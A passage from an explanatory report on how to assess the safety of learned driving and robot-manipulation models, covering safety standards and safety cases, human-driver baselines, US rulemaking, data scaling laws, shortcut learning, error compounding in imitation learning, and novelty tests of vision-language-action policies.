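| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known to the developer** | The car stops for a pedestrian at a marked crossing, as tests have shown | Low sun blinds the camera, and the developer knows it |
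| **Unknown to the developer** | The car would cope with a parade float, but nobody has checked | The car would misread a mirrored lorry, and nobody suspects it |

The developer searches for unsafe scenarios that are still unknown. After finding one, it can improve the system or narrow the operating domain until the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO 21448 doesn't set one acceptable rate for every vehicle, so the developer has to state and justify its own.

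"Known" here means known to the developer, regardless of how rare a scenario is or whether the training data include it. A scene can appear in millions of hours of recordings without anyone noticing that the model handles it badly. The main difficulty with the standard is that nobody can count undiscovered problems. A developer can, however, track how often new kinds of problem turn up. If they keep appearing at the same pace, many probably remain.

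### From a rate to a safety case

A safety case is a written argument that the evidence shows a system meets its tolerable failure rate, for a stated use in a stated place. UL 4600, a US standard for driverless products first published in 2020, centres on the safety case. For the delivery robot, the main claim might be that it wrongly leaves the kerb less than once in a million hours. Supporting claims would cover the model's error rate, the kerb sensor and the independence of model and sensor, each with its own evidence.

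UL 4600 lists topics the safety case must address, but doesn't set a required failure rate or a fixed set of road tests. It also requires the company to monitor after launch whether its assumptions hold. If the robots' logs showed that vehicles were close three times in ten instead of one time in ten, the company would have to revise the safety case.

SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Evaluation of Behavioral Competencies*, written by an industry consortium, describes a method in which manufacturers link each driving skill to key scenarios in the operating domain and use the test results as evidence in the safety case.

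The company seeking approval usually writes the safety case itself, which is the method's weakness. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. The official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. UL 4600 therefore requires an independent assessment, which helps only if the assessor looks for reasons to reject the argument.

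ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the road-vehicle standards to AI components. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It covers safety requirements for the AI component and for its data, from collection to maintenance. An assessor could use it to ask how many recordings show wheelchair users at a kerb after dark, and why the developer thinks that is enough. This makes the data easier to inspect, but the data is still a set of examples used in place of a written specification.

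At the end of 2025, neither the US aviation regulator, the FAA, nor its European counterpart, EASA, offered a settled route to approval for a neural network that flies an airliner on its own. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from systems that keep learning in service, and proposes to begin with low-risk uses. EASA's 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists or works alongside people, but not more autonomous systems. EASA asks developers for "learning assurance", meaning checks on the data, the training and the trained model in addition to the usual software checks. In November 2025 it put its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI out for consultation.

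### Which human driver to compare with

Road regulators often set a tolerable rate by comparing the machine with a human driver. The average driver is the easiest comparison, because crash statistics already exist. Traffic crashes killed about 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2024. At an assumed average of 30 miles per hour, that is one death in roughly 2.8 million hours of driving.

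This average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it is a low standard. A total crash rate also hides failures that cluster in a few situations. As an opinion article in Streetsblog points out, a robotaxi can be safer than people overall and still cause serious trouble in situations such as when a police officer's signals contradict the traffic light.

The article proposes that manufacturers identify such conditions in advance and show what the car does in each, including when its confidence drops. They would also have to define what a remote helper may authorise. This last requirement would be directly relevant to the Austin case, in which a remote assistant's wrong answer led a Waymo car to pass a stopped school bus.

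The UK chose a stricter comparison in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires the government's safety principles to aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase resembles the test in British law for careless and dangerous driving, which courts apply to one person's conduct in one situation. It does not specify a tolerable number of failures per million hours.

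UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, quantifies a similar idea for certain motorway situations. Its model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive that another car is cutting in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. If this driver could have avoided the collision, the automated system must avoid it too. The test is clear, but it works only for situations that someone has already described and modelled, and there is no agreed reaction to something like a mattress falling off a van.

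Waymo has modelled a sober driver who always watches the road, and a 2026 model from Waymo and TU Delft represents a careful driver. After the collision in Santa Monica, Waymo said a fully attentive driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour, while its car had slowed to under 6. That comparison starts when the child appears, but a careful driver passing a school at drop-off time might already have slowed down. In a rare situation, that earlier caution may matter more than a fast reaction.

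There is reason to demand more of a machine than the short test people take to get a driving licence. As the trade publication AI Online notes, that test doesn't show a person's skill in every situation. But examiners can rely on what people generally know, such as that a child may be behind a ball rolling into the road. They have no such basis for assuming that a network that passes the same test has learned this.

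### How far the US standards have got

US federal vehicle standards mostly concern the vehicle itself, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that they were designed primarily around human drivers. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been adapting them. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles without manual controls while keeping the existing stopping distances, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A car could meet these distances and still fail to recognise what it should stop for. On the same day, the agency withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme on the safety, transparency and evaluation of automated vehicles.

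Standards for the driving itself are at a much earlier stage. The federal regulatory agenda of 7 July, summarised in Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026), includes a new rulemaking on how to assess automated driving. The Office of Management and Budget's entry lists it at the "prerule stage", with an advance notice due in October 2026. An agency uses such a notice to ask for comments before it has written a rule, and it would still have to publish a proposal, consider the responses and issue a final version.

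Later that month, NHTSA announced in *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* that it was "accelerating" the first performance standards. A three-year, $5 million consortium with an SAE affiliate will gather data for them. In the same announcement, NHTSA allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years under a temporary exemption, so commercial deployment will probably run well ahead of the standards. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that the consortium should not replace binding rules.

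The national strategy of 3 September still lists standards for driving competency as an aim, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), dated 19 November, covers a lighting proposal and a workshop planned for December but doesn't mention the advance notice on performance. NHTSA therefore appears to have missed its October date, and no federal performance standard for automated driving is in force.

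The planned tests may also miss rare failures. According to the Office of Management and Budget, NHTSA expects to test specific driving skills with methods that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable", and to choose metrics that predict and track safety. Repeatable tests let a regulator treat every manufacturer alike. But developers can train on a published list of scenarios, and a car that passes them all may still fail in others. Regulators could detect such failures with the metrics that track safety, but only after the cars are in service.

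## Explaining why a model succeeds or fails in a new situation

A model can do well in a new place for several reasons, and an assessor needs to know which one applies to judge where else the model is likely to succeed. A robot that opens an unfamiliar fridge because its training data contain thousands of fridges will probably open the next one too. But if every kitchen example in its data involved opening the fridge, it may open the fridge even when someone asks it to open the oven.

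### Training data that already cover the new case

A VLA's web training may have included an object that is missing from the robot recordings. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much such exposure matters. They listed 4,029 concepts that appear in common tests of image models, such as goldfish or brushing teeth. In five public datasets of 3 million to 400 million images each, they counted the training images that showed each concept and named it in the caption. They compared these counts with the performance of 34 models that either match images to descriptions or generate images.

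Performance rose by about the same number of points with each tenfold increase in a concept's training examples. The pattern also appeared in models trained on 30 million computer-generated examples with a different mix of concepts, which is evidence against the explanation that common objects are simply easier to recognise. It persisted when the training data left out the 50 million images most similar to the test images. The researchers concluded that much of the apparent zero-shot ability came from concepts that were in the training data.

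Under this relationship, collecting more data reduces errors on rare concepts proportionally less than errors on common ones. Suppose each tenfold increase in examples of an object adds 10 percentage points to accuracy, and a model recognises a common object 80% of the time and one a thousand times rarer 50% of the time. If the developer collects ten times as much data with the same mix, accuracy on both rises by 10 points. Errors on the common object halve, from 20% to 10%, but errors on the rare one fall by only a fifth, from 50% to 40%. If an object is still absent from the larger collection, the extra data does not improve the model's accuracy on it.

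Over two-thirds of the concepts were almost absent from the datasets, and those that were rare in one dataset tended to be rare in the others. Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest, including eggnog and the wormsnake. Forty models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. The gap was narrowing among the larger models, where each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts. A low count in the data therefore does not permanently determine how well models perform on a concept.

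These were image models from 2024 or earlier, and none controlled a machine. Robot researchers have since focused on data variety. *Teach and Grow* (2026) reviews this work and notes that adding new environments and objects often helps more than adding examples of the same condition.

### Recombining familiar parts

A model can also succeed in a new situation because its training covered the parts, even if never in combination, as when π0.7 folded a T-shirt on a robot for which it had no folding data.

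A model's success in a new situation often depends partly on pretraining. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), researchers used demonstrations to train a robot arm to pick up a drinks bottle, tilt it over a mug and set it down on a coaster. They tested it with new bottles in new rooms and scored it from 0 to 1. The robot scored 0.90 with a vision network pretrained on a large collection of images, but 0.03 when the same network was trained from scratch on the demonstrations alone. It scored 0 when the researchers kept the pretrained network fixed instead of adapting it to the task, so pretraining was not enough on its own.

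Web data help a robot less with movement than with recognising objects. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats breadth and precision as largely separate, so a robot can recognise an object it has never handled and still lack the skill to insert it into a tight slot. It cites RT-2 as a model whose physical skills remained limited by its robot data.

Driving examples are easier to collect, because a car can record how everyone around it moves. In the Waymo study *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the paths of other road users, leaving out Waymo's own car. The models could still predict the Waymo car's path reasonably well. Training on ten miles of observing others helped as much as training on two to three miles of demonstrations by the car's own driver. However, Waymo's cars had recorded all the data, so the other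 road users were always close to a Waymo car and often in the same traffic.

Felix and Yanase (2026) argue in *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* that diversity determines which situations a robot's training data cover, while the amount of data makes the robot reliable in those situations. They work for runibiLABS, which is developing a low-cost robot that many people could use to record such data, and they haven't yet tested their prediction that more contributors will lead to more zero-shot success. The distinction is still useful to an assessor, because a wide range of successes suggests diverse data but doesn't show how many examples of any one situation the model was trained on.

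Recombination can also fail when the parts interact. A driving model may have learned to pull over for an ambulance and to drive through a roundabout. If it meets an ambulance on a roundabout, pulling over may block the ambulance. An assessor who finds both situations in the training data should also check whether the right response to each is still right when they occur together.

### How much data a tenfold improvement takes

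Researchers describe how performance improves with more data, larger models or more computation by fitting a curve called a scaling law. Its usual form for data is a power law:

error ≈ B / D^b

Here D is the amount of data, B is a constant, and the exponent b determines how quickly the error falls. To cut the error tenfold, a developer must make D^b ten times larger, which takes 10^(1/b) times as much data.

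| Exponent b | Data needed to cut errors tenfold | Data needed to cut errors a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.3 | about 2,150 times | about 4.6 million times |
| 0.2 | 100,000 times | 10 billion times |

Language models follow such curves closely. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, cites 2020 work in which some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The evidence for robots covers a much smaller range.

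*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* was an early attempt to measure, on real robots, how performance improves with more training data. People recorded demonstrations with a hand-held gripper in up to 32 environments, each with a different object. As the number of environments and objects grew, the gap between the robots' scores and a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law. Extra demonstrations in the same environments soon stopped helping, and the researchers recommend about 50 demonstrations per environment when there are 32 environments. Robots trained this way succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of attempts on four tasks in new environments.

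For the task of placing a computer mouse on its pad, the researchers predicted that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs of environment and object, but they didn't test this. In a separate test with 32 pairs, the score was about 0.93. To reach 0.99, the shortfall from a perfect score would have to shrink about sevenfold with 37 times as many pairs, which implies an exponent of roughly 0.5. At that rate, a score of 0.999 would take on the order of 100,000 pairs. This is a long extrapolation from a line through six points, and the score can't be converted into a failure rate because it gives partial credit.

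Newer robot datasets are much larger. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success on 25 tasks kept rising as the pretraining data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with similar trends on three types of robot. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) uses more than 100,000 hours of recordings. *Physical AI* also lists a power law that the company Generalist AI reported over more than 270,000 hours. The company published it on its blog without peer review and measured prediction error, not task success.

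Hours of recordings can be a misleading measure of variety. *Physical AI* points out that robot recordings resemble each other so closely that much of a dataset behaves like repeated data, and even language models gain little after about four passes through the same text. *Physical AI* adds that an exponent partly reflects how researchers measured it, so an assessor shouldn't apply b from one study to another company's model.

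The exponent may not even stay constant for one type of model. *RoboJEPA* (2026) studies world models, which predict how a scene will change. It fitted several curves to the errors of models with up to 2 billion parameters, then used the curves to predict the errors of models with 4 and 8 billion. The standard power law's predictions were off by two to three times as much as those of a curve whose exponent changes with the amount of computation.

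### Scaling in driving, and the errors that remain

Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. They then tested models of increasing size in closed loop, in 30-second simulated scenes. A scene counted as a failure if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The number of failures fell as training computation increased. This was encouraging because several earlier studies had found that models which predict recorded paths better don't necessarily drive better.

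A safety assessor cannot read a collision rate from the curve, because the count combines collisions with hesitation. The computation also varied by only a little more than two orders of magnitude, which the researchers warn is too narrow a range to establish a power law. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) describes two other driving studies, one in which performance improved roughly with the logarithm of the data and another that found a power law.

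The Waymo results also fit better with a constant added to the curve:

error ≈ E + B / D^b

E is a floor, the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. *Mind to Hand* (2025) uses a curve with the same term for robot manipulation. If the error is 10% now and the floor is 2%, more of the same data can never cut the error tenfold. A floor can be harmless, though, because two good drivers may choose different speeds on the same road, and no model can predict exactly which one a particular driver will choose. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that their floor comes mainly from the limited dataset, overlapping examples and the simplified scene descriptions given to the models. A developer could improve all three.

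Rare situations may also account for more of the failures than their frequency suggests. Suppose the power law holds separately for each kind of situation, with b = 0.3, and the training data contain each kind in proportion to how often it occurs. A kind that is a thousand times rarer than another then has a failure probability about eight times as high (1,000^0.3 ≈ 7.9), so it causes about 126 times fewer failures instead of a thousand times fewer. A city could easily have 126 kinds of situation that rare, and together they would cause as many failures as the common one.

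Developers can improve these odds by choosing what data to collect. Baniodeh and colleagues acknowledge that their data consist largely of uninteresting driving, such as going straight. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding randomly chosen ones. Developers can select rare situations this way if someone can describe them or find them in the logs. For a situation nobody has thought of, they still depend on chance or on the model combining what it learned from other situations.

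### Acting on the look of the scene

Sometimes a model succeeds for a reason that won't hold elsewhere, which researchers call a shortcut. For example, if every recording with a cabinet in view shows a robot opening it, the model can predict the action from the picture alone, without using the instruction.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, explain the problem with a formula from information theory:

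I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is how much the action a reveals about the instruction ℓ once the image v is known. The right side is how uncertain the instruction remains given the image. If the image always determines the instruction, this uncertainty is zero, so the recordings contain no evidence that the action depends on the words.

To see how far a model could get this way, the researchers trained a VLA on images only, with no instructions at all, and compared it with the normal version in simulation:

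| Test | Success with instructions | Success with images only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tabletop tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |
| SimplerEnv, scenes that look unlike the training data | 55.2% | almost 0% |

In the first four tests, the scene largely reveals the task, so a model without instructions does almost as well as one with them. In LIBERO Goal, the same bowls, stove and drawer appear in several tasks, so the model without instructions can only guess which one to do. For SimplerEnv, both models learned from real recordings. Their training errors were fairly close, at 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them, so someone who saw only the training results would have had little reason to expect one of them to fail almost every time.

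The experiment shows that a shortcut is available, but a model that receives instructions doesn't necessarily use it. The normal version scored 97.4% on LIBERO Goal, so it must have used the instructions there. An assessor can't tell from a high score on the first four tests whether a model used the instructions or the shortcut.

As a remedy, Lian and colleagues train the network with and without access to the instruction, and reward it when its internal representation of the action carries information about the instruction that the image lacks. This raised success on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%. On a real robot arm, it raised success with a block of an unfamiliar colour from 2 in 30 attempts to 9 in 30. The real-robot tests covered only simple pick-and-place tasks. The researchers also recommend recording several different tasks in the same scene, so that the network has to use the words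 to get the action right.

Models that don't process language can also learn shortcuts. A driving model might learn to stop at junctions when the car in front stops, rather than when the light is red. It would perform well in ordinary traffic, even in a new city, but it would run a red light if the car in front did.

### How small errors grow in closed loop

Small errors can build up over a long task, and the possible damage is easiest to calculate if every action is either right or wrong.

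1. Let e be the chance of a wrong action at any one step, as long as the machine is in situations like those in the demonstrations. The task has T steps, and each wrong action costs 1.
2. If the machine returns to a familiar situation after every mistake, the expected cost of the whole task is eT.
3. In the worst case, it never returns. The first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar, and every later action is wrong too. If the first mistake comes at step t, the cost is T − t + 1.
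4. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most e. The expected cost is therefore at most e(T + (T − 1) + … + 1), which equals eT(T + 1)/2, or about half of eT².

If the chance of a mistake at each step is e = 0.0001 and a run lasts T = 1,000 steps, a machine that always recovers makes 0.1 wrong actions per run on average. A machine that never recovers makes at most about 50. (eT² is 100, but theorists usually ignore constant factors such as the half.) In both cases about one run in ten contains a mistake. In that run, the machine that recovers makes about one wrong action, while the other goes wrong for about 500 steps on average.

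At ten decisions a second, 1,000 steps is less than two minutes of driving. To reduce the worst case to 0.1 wrong actions per run, the developer would need an e of about one in five million. A test that compares the model's actions with a human's on recorded scenes estimates only e, so it can't show whether the model recovers from its mistakes.

Most real tasks lie between these extremes. The calculation also treats each action as either matching the expert's or not, which works for chess moves but not for controlling cars and robot arms. A steering angle, for example, almost never matches the expert's exactly. If every mismatch counted as an error, nearly every action would be wrong and the limit would be useless, so the analysis has to consider how far off each action is.

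Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that errors can then grow much faster. They constructed control problems in which the model's error in operation after H steps is at least about 1.05^H times its best achievable error on the expert's data, up to a cap. The factor is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. The result applies to what they call simple policies, which respond smoothly to the current state and either have no randomness or add the same amount in every state.

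This can happen even in a stable system, where the effect of a small push fades on its own. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that look the same in the demonstrations, so the learner can't distinguish them. The corrections that steady one system make the other unstable. If the system is naturally unstable, like a two-legged robot that falls over unless it keeps balancing, the proof covers every method that learns only from recorded demonstrations.

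These are deliberately difficult cases, and the theorem doesn't imply that a particular car's errors grow by 5% a step. But it does rule out a general guarantee that a small error on recorded data means a small error in operation. An assessor therefore needs evidence from closed-loop runs, including some in which the machine starts slightly off course.

### Corrective data, action chunks and reinforcement learning

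Developers can add demonstrations of how to recover from mistakes. In DAgger, the model controls the machine, an expert labels the situations it reaches with the actions the expert would have taken, and the developer retrains the model on the enlarged dataset. The model then has examples for situations its own mistakes lead to. The expert can also vary the original demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that ordinary imitation limits the growth of errors if the expert's data are spread widely enough around the usual path. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* recommends starting each demonstration with the gripper at a different height and angle, because a robot trained without this variation works only from certain starting positions.

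Demonstrating recoveries is harder when a mistake can kill. A person can show a robot arm how to recover from a bad grip a hundred times, but nobody should put a car on a collision course on a public road to record the escape. DAgger also corrects only the mistakes that occur while the expert is watching, and a situation that comes up once in a million miles will probably never occur during those sessions.

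Action chunks reduce the number of decisions. If a robot executes 25 actions from each set of images, a run of 1,000 actions takes 40 decisions. The benefit depends on how often a whole chunk goes wrong. If the chance is still 0.0001, the same as for a single action, the worst case falls from about 50 wrong actions to about 2. If a chunk is 25 times as likely to go wrong as a single action, the worst case remains about 50.

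For continuous actions, chunks also help by interrupting the feedback that can make an error grow from one step to the next. Simchowitz and colleagues tested this on a simulated version of one of their difficult systems. Plain imitation built up large errors, a diffusion policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions improved the diffusion policy further. Doing nothing eventually beat every learned policy, because the system was stable by itself. A car in traffic can't rely on doing nothing, and longer chunks also delay its reaction to anything new in the road.

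Reinforcement learning lets the model act, scores the result and makes successful actions more likely. The model can then learn from the consequences of its own mistakes, which it can't do from recorded demonstrations. This benefit depends on the model trying out actions itself. The lower bound for simple policies also applies to offline reinforcement learning, which uses only existing recordings.

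Since a car can't practise collisions on the street, most of this training has to happen in a simulator, and the model may learn behaviour that works only there. The developer also has to put a number on every outcome that matters. If the score rewards progress and penalises only collisions, a car that passes within centimetres of a cyclist loses no points. Rare situations are also as rare in practice runs as on the road unless someone makes them more frequent, which again requires knowing about them beforehand.

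## Testing performance in new situations

A novelty test measures how much worse a machine performs when something about its task changes. The result depends heavily on what counts as new and what counts as success, so the tester has to define both before the first run.

### Building a novelty test

Take the pavement delivery robot again, and suppose its maker wants to move it to a second town. All the robot's own training recordings come from the first town, where the kerbs are grey granite. A tester could proceed like this:

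1. **State the training set.** The tester lists the streets, seasons and hours in the recordings, along with any web images and other robots' recordings that the developer used. If this list has gaps, nobody can be sure that a test case is new.
2. **Choose what changes.** This could be the objects, the place, the wording of the instruction, the layout or the task itself. Changing one thing at a time shows which of them causes trouble. Here the tester starts with the kerb, which is red brick in the second town.
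3. **Pair each new case with a familiar one.** The robot approaches a granite kerb and a brick kerb of the same height, in the same light and traffic and from the same distance.
4. **Fix the success criterion.** The robot must stop at the kerb, wait for a gap and reach the other side within 60 seconds. The same rule applies to both kerbs, and the tester writes it down before seeing any results.
5. **Count safety violations separately.** A robot that makes a cyclist swerve and still gets across in time has completed its task dangerously. A robot that never leaves the pavement has failed safely.

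Suppose the tester runs 100 pairs. The robot succeeds at both kerbs in 70 pairs, only at the granite kerb in 15, only at the brick kerb in 5 and at neither in 10. Its success rate therefore falls from 85% at the granite kerb to 75% at the brick kerb. The tester should look for an effect of the new kerb in the 15 pairs where the robot succeeded only at the granite one. The 10 double failures suggest a difficulty that is present with either kerb. Some pairs will differ only by luck, so the tester should repeat each case several times.

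### Familiar tasks with new details

In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind in simulation. The reference training set was LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks on which all 12 tested VLAs had trained. They wrote 270 scenarios, split equally among six abilities, such as recognising objects, understanding spatial relations and combining several skills. The familiar scenarios were fresh examples of the kinds of task in LIBERO. The new ones contained objects, layouts, wordings or task structures that LIBERO lacks. Each model attempted every scenario 50 times.

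| Model | Success on familiar kinds of task | Success on new kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 64.1% | 45.5% |
| DeepThinkVLA | 47.2% | 14.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 37.3% | 3.2% |
| SimpleVLA-RL | 12.3% | 0.9% |
| Nora | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| Mean of all 12 models | 32.9% | 7.2% |

SimpleVLA-RL has a reported success rate of 99.1% on LIBERO, but scored only 8.0% over all the scenarios here. Most of the drop appeared even on new examples of familiar kinds of task, where it scored 12.3%. This suggests that much of its LIBERO score reflects practice on particular scenes. The time limit may explain part of the drop, because a robot acting correctly still failed if it took more than 1.1 times as many steps as people needed on average.

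The mean also combines very different results. π0.5 kept about 70% of its success rate on the new tasks, while the other 11 models averaged less than 4%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that π0.5's varied training data may be one reason. Those data also make it harder to know how new the tasks were to it.

The *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from the robot company X Square Robot, describes a test of four models that had the same last stage of training, using demonstrations recorded in a simulated green booth. The company tested the models in the booth and in settings with different backgrounds, lighting and tables. For some tasks it also changed the objects, layouts and instructions. The company's own model did best, succeeding in 53.9% of tabletop trials in the booth and 34.3% elsewhere, while π0.5 fell from 26.1% to 16.1%. The other two scored below 5% even in the booth. The company's stake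 in the result is a reason to be cautious about the ranking, but it had no obvious motive to exaggerate its own model's drop.

The drop varied greatly by task. The best model's success at putting fruit in a basket fell only from 97.5% to 87.5%, but its success at putting a cup on a plate fell from 90% to zero. It followed instructions containing a negation in only 2.5% of trials outside the booth. On one task, picking objects off a turntable, its success rose from zero to 32.5%, so the two versions of that task probably differed in difficulty as well as familiarity.

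X Square Robot also tested a wheeled robot on three carrying tasks, such as moving a bottle to a bin. The backgrounds and the look of the tables changed, but the objects, their arrangement and the tasks stayed the same. Success fell from 58.3% to 5.0% (6 of 120 attempts). An assessor might not consider a different tabletop a new situation.

### Choosing which changes to combine

Moving to a new place usually changes several things at once. Xiao and colleagues studied the effect by measuring how much of its normal performance a model keeps under a disturbance, where 100 means no loss. They first changed one thing at a time for the two strongest models. Softer or brighter general lighting made almost no difference, with scores between 92 and 103. Shifting the camera image lowered the score to 64 at worst, random errors in the arm's movements to 30, and an unusual starting position to 14.

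They had 268 such settings, which could form tens of thousands of pairs and far more larger combinations. Nobody can test them all, so they selected conditions actively, using early results to decide what to test next:

1. They tried every setting on 18 scenarios of varying difficulty and kept the most damaging values.
2. They built combinations from these values and tried them on the same two models.
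3. They kept the combinations that hurt both models, and ran all 12 models on those.

For step 3 they ranked combinations by the harmonic mean of the two models' performance losses, which stays low unless both losses are high. If one model loses 90% of its performance on a combination and the other loses 10%, the ordinary mean is 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18. A combination on which each model loses 50% has a harmonic mean of 0.5, so it ranks higher. The ranking therefore favours weaknesses that the models share over those specific to one model.

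| What changed | Performance kept, mean of 12 models |
|---|---|
| Errors in the arm's movements, starting position | 16.5 |
| Object size, errors in the arm's movements, image shift, camera height | 8.5 |
| Eight factors, including background, lighting and a partly blocked image | 2.9 |

A model that withstands one combination of changes may not withstand another. When only the arm's movements and starting position changed, X-VLA kept 52.4% of its performance, more than any other model, but it kept 3.5% under the four-factor combination.

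The table doesn't isolate the effect of combining changes, because the number of factors also grows and the researchers chose each combination for how much it reduced performance. It also doesn't show how often a robot would fail in ordinary operation. Active selection finds weaknesses efficiently, but to estimate a failure rate, a tester needs cases to occur as often in the test as they do in operation, or needs to weight them to correct for the difference. With enough time, a tester can run one set of cases chosen to cause failures and another drawn at random from the operating domain, and report the results separately.

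### Different policies, shared failures

A second model adds little protection if it fails in the same situations as the first. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, a study of five policies in simulated homes, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) tested whether models of different designs fail in the same situations.

The researchers gave the policies eight tasks that need some everyday reasoning, such as picking up an object in a crowd of others or taking a hot pan by the handle. None of the policies had trained on these tasks. Most tasks had 1,000 scenes, and the researchers kept only scenes that a conventional planner with full access to the simulator's data could solve. The highest success rate on any task was 26.6%, for grasping an object by the right part, and no policy retrieved an object from a drawer. With five or more objects close to the target, the policies succeeded less than half as often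 as with none, mainly because the robots reached for the wrong object.

To see whether the policies failed on the same scenes, the researchers compared three of them on the 1,000 scenes with crowded objects: π0.5, MolmoAct2, which estimates depth before it acts, and DreamZero, which is built on a world model. If their successes had been independent, their individual success rates would predict about 5.5 scenes where all three succeeded, but there were 38. Scenes tended to be easy or hard for all three policies alike.

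Guru and colleagues suspect that the policies did worse in clutter because of their training data. Developers had tuned all of them on DROID, a large public collection of robot recordings. In a sample of 396 DROID episodes, only about one in six had four or more objects near the target. Their explanation is still a hypothesis, because the study didn't test the same policies after training them on more crowded scenes. A planner that combines separate modules instead of using a single trained policy succeeded almost twice as often as the best policy, but it also got worse as the clutter increased, so some of the difficulty seems to come from the scenes themselves.

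If a developer claims that a second model will catch the first one's mistakes, the evidence has to include how often both fail in the same scene. An assessor shouldn't accept a different architecture as proof that the models fail independently.

### Success and collisions

Many benchmarks record only whether the robot finished its task. In *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), Cui, Zhang and colleagues also recorded collisions. They trained eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free simulated demonstrations of safe grasping, working alongside a person, avoiding objects on a table, and avoiding a hand holding something. Each of these four suites had three levels of difficulty, and they left the hardest out of the training data. A run ended at the first safety violation and counted as a failure.

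π0.5 had the highest success rate overall. The researchers then made changes to the easiest level of the table-avoidance tasks to see how it would respond:

| Change | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 2.7% |
| Different background scene | 60.0% | 2.0% |
| Unfamiliar object | 56.7% | 3.3% |
| Noise in the image | 58.0% | 3.3% |
| Different camera view | 60.7% | 4.7% |
| Different starting position | 60.3% | 4.7% |
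| Different layout | 56.3% | 6.3% |

With a different layout, success fell by less than two percentage points, but the collision rate more than doubled. Someone who looked only at success would have thought the layout hardly mattered. The smaller differences between collision rates could easily be due to chance, because each task had only ten trials with each of three random seeds.

Most failures didn't involve a collision. At the hardest level of avoiding a hand, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of runs, collided in 10.0%, and failed without hitting anything in the remaining 38.7%. Cui and colleagues found that robots often stopped for too long, moved back and forth until time ran out, or carefully picked up the wrong object. Whether such a failure is harmless depends on the machine. A robot arm can usually stop above a table without endangering anyone, but a car that stops on a railway crossing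 is in danger.

Using ten times as many demonstrations per task reduced the collision rate at this level from 12.7% to 10.0% and raised the success rate from 48.9% to 51.3%. A robot that still collides in one run out of ten is far from ready to work around people's hands.

The effect of the withheld level also depended on what had changed. π0.5's success rate at safe grasping fell from 78.7% at the easiest level to 35.3% when objects lay in unfamiliar orientations. In the tasks with a person, where the hardest level reworded the instructions, it fell only from 84.7% to 83.3%. A developer could accurately describe either result as performance outside the training data.

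### Evidence that models can cope with new tasks

Some systems do just as well on unseen tasks as on seen ones. *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) gave an ordinary coding agent terminal access to a simulated robot's software. The agent, Claude Code running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, wrote its own programs to measure distances from camera data and move the arm. On multi-step kitchen tasks, it succeeded in 26.3% of trials on the benchmark's "seen" tasks and 28.1% on its "unseen" tasks. RLDX-1, a policy trained on robot data, succeeded on only 5.0% of the unseen tasks.

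The agent scored equally on seen and unseen tasks because it had no robot training, so the tasks classed as seen were no more familiar to it than the others. The comparison is still useful as a control because it suggests that the unseen tasks aren't much harder in themselves, which makes unfamiliarity a more likely reason for a trained policy's poor score on them.

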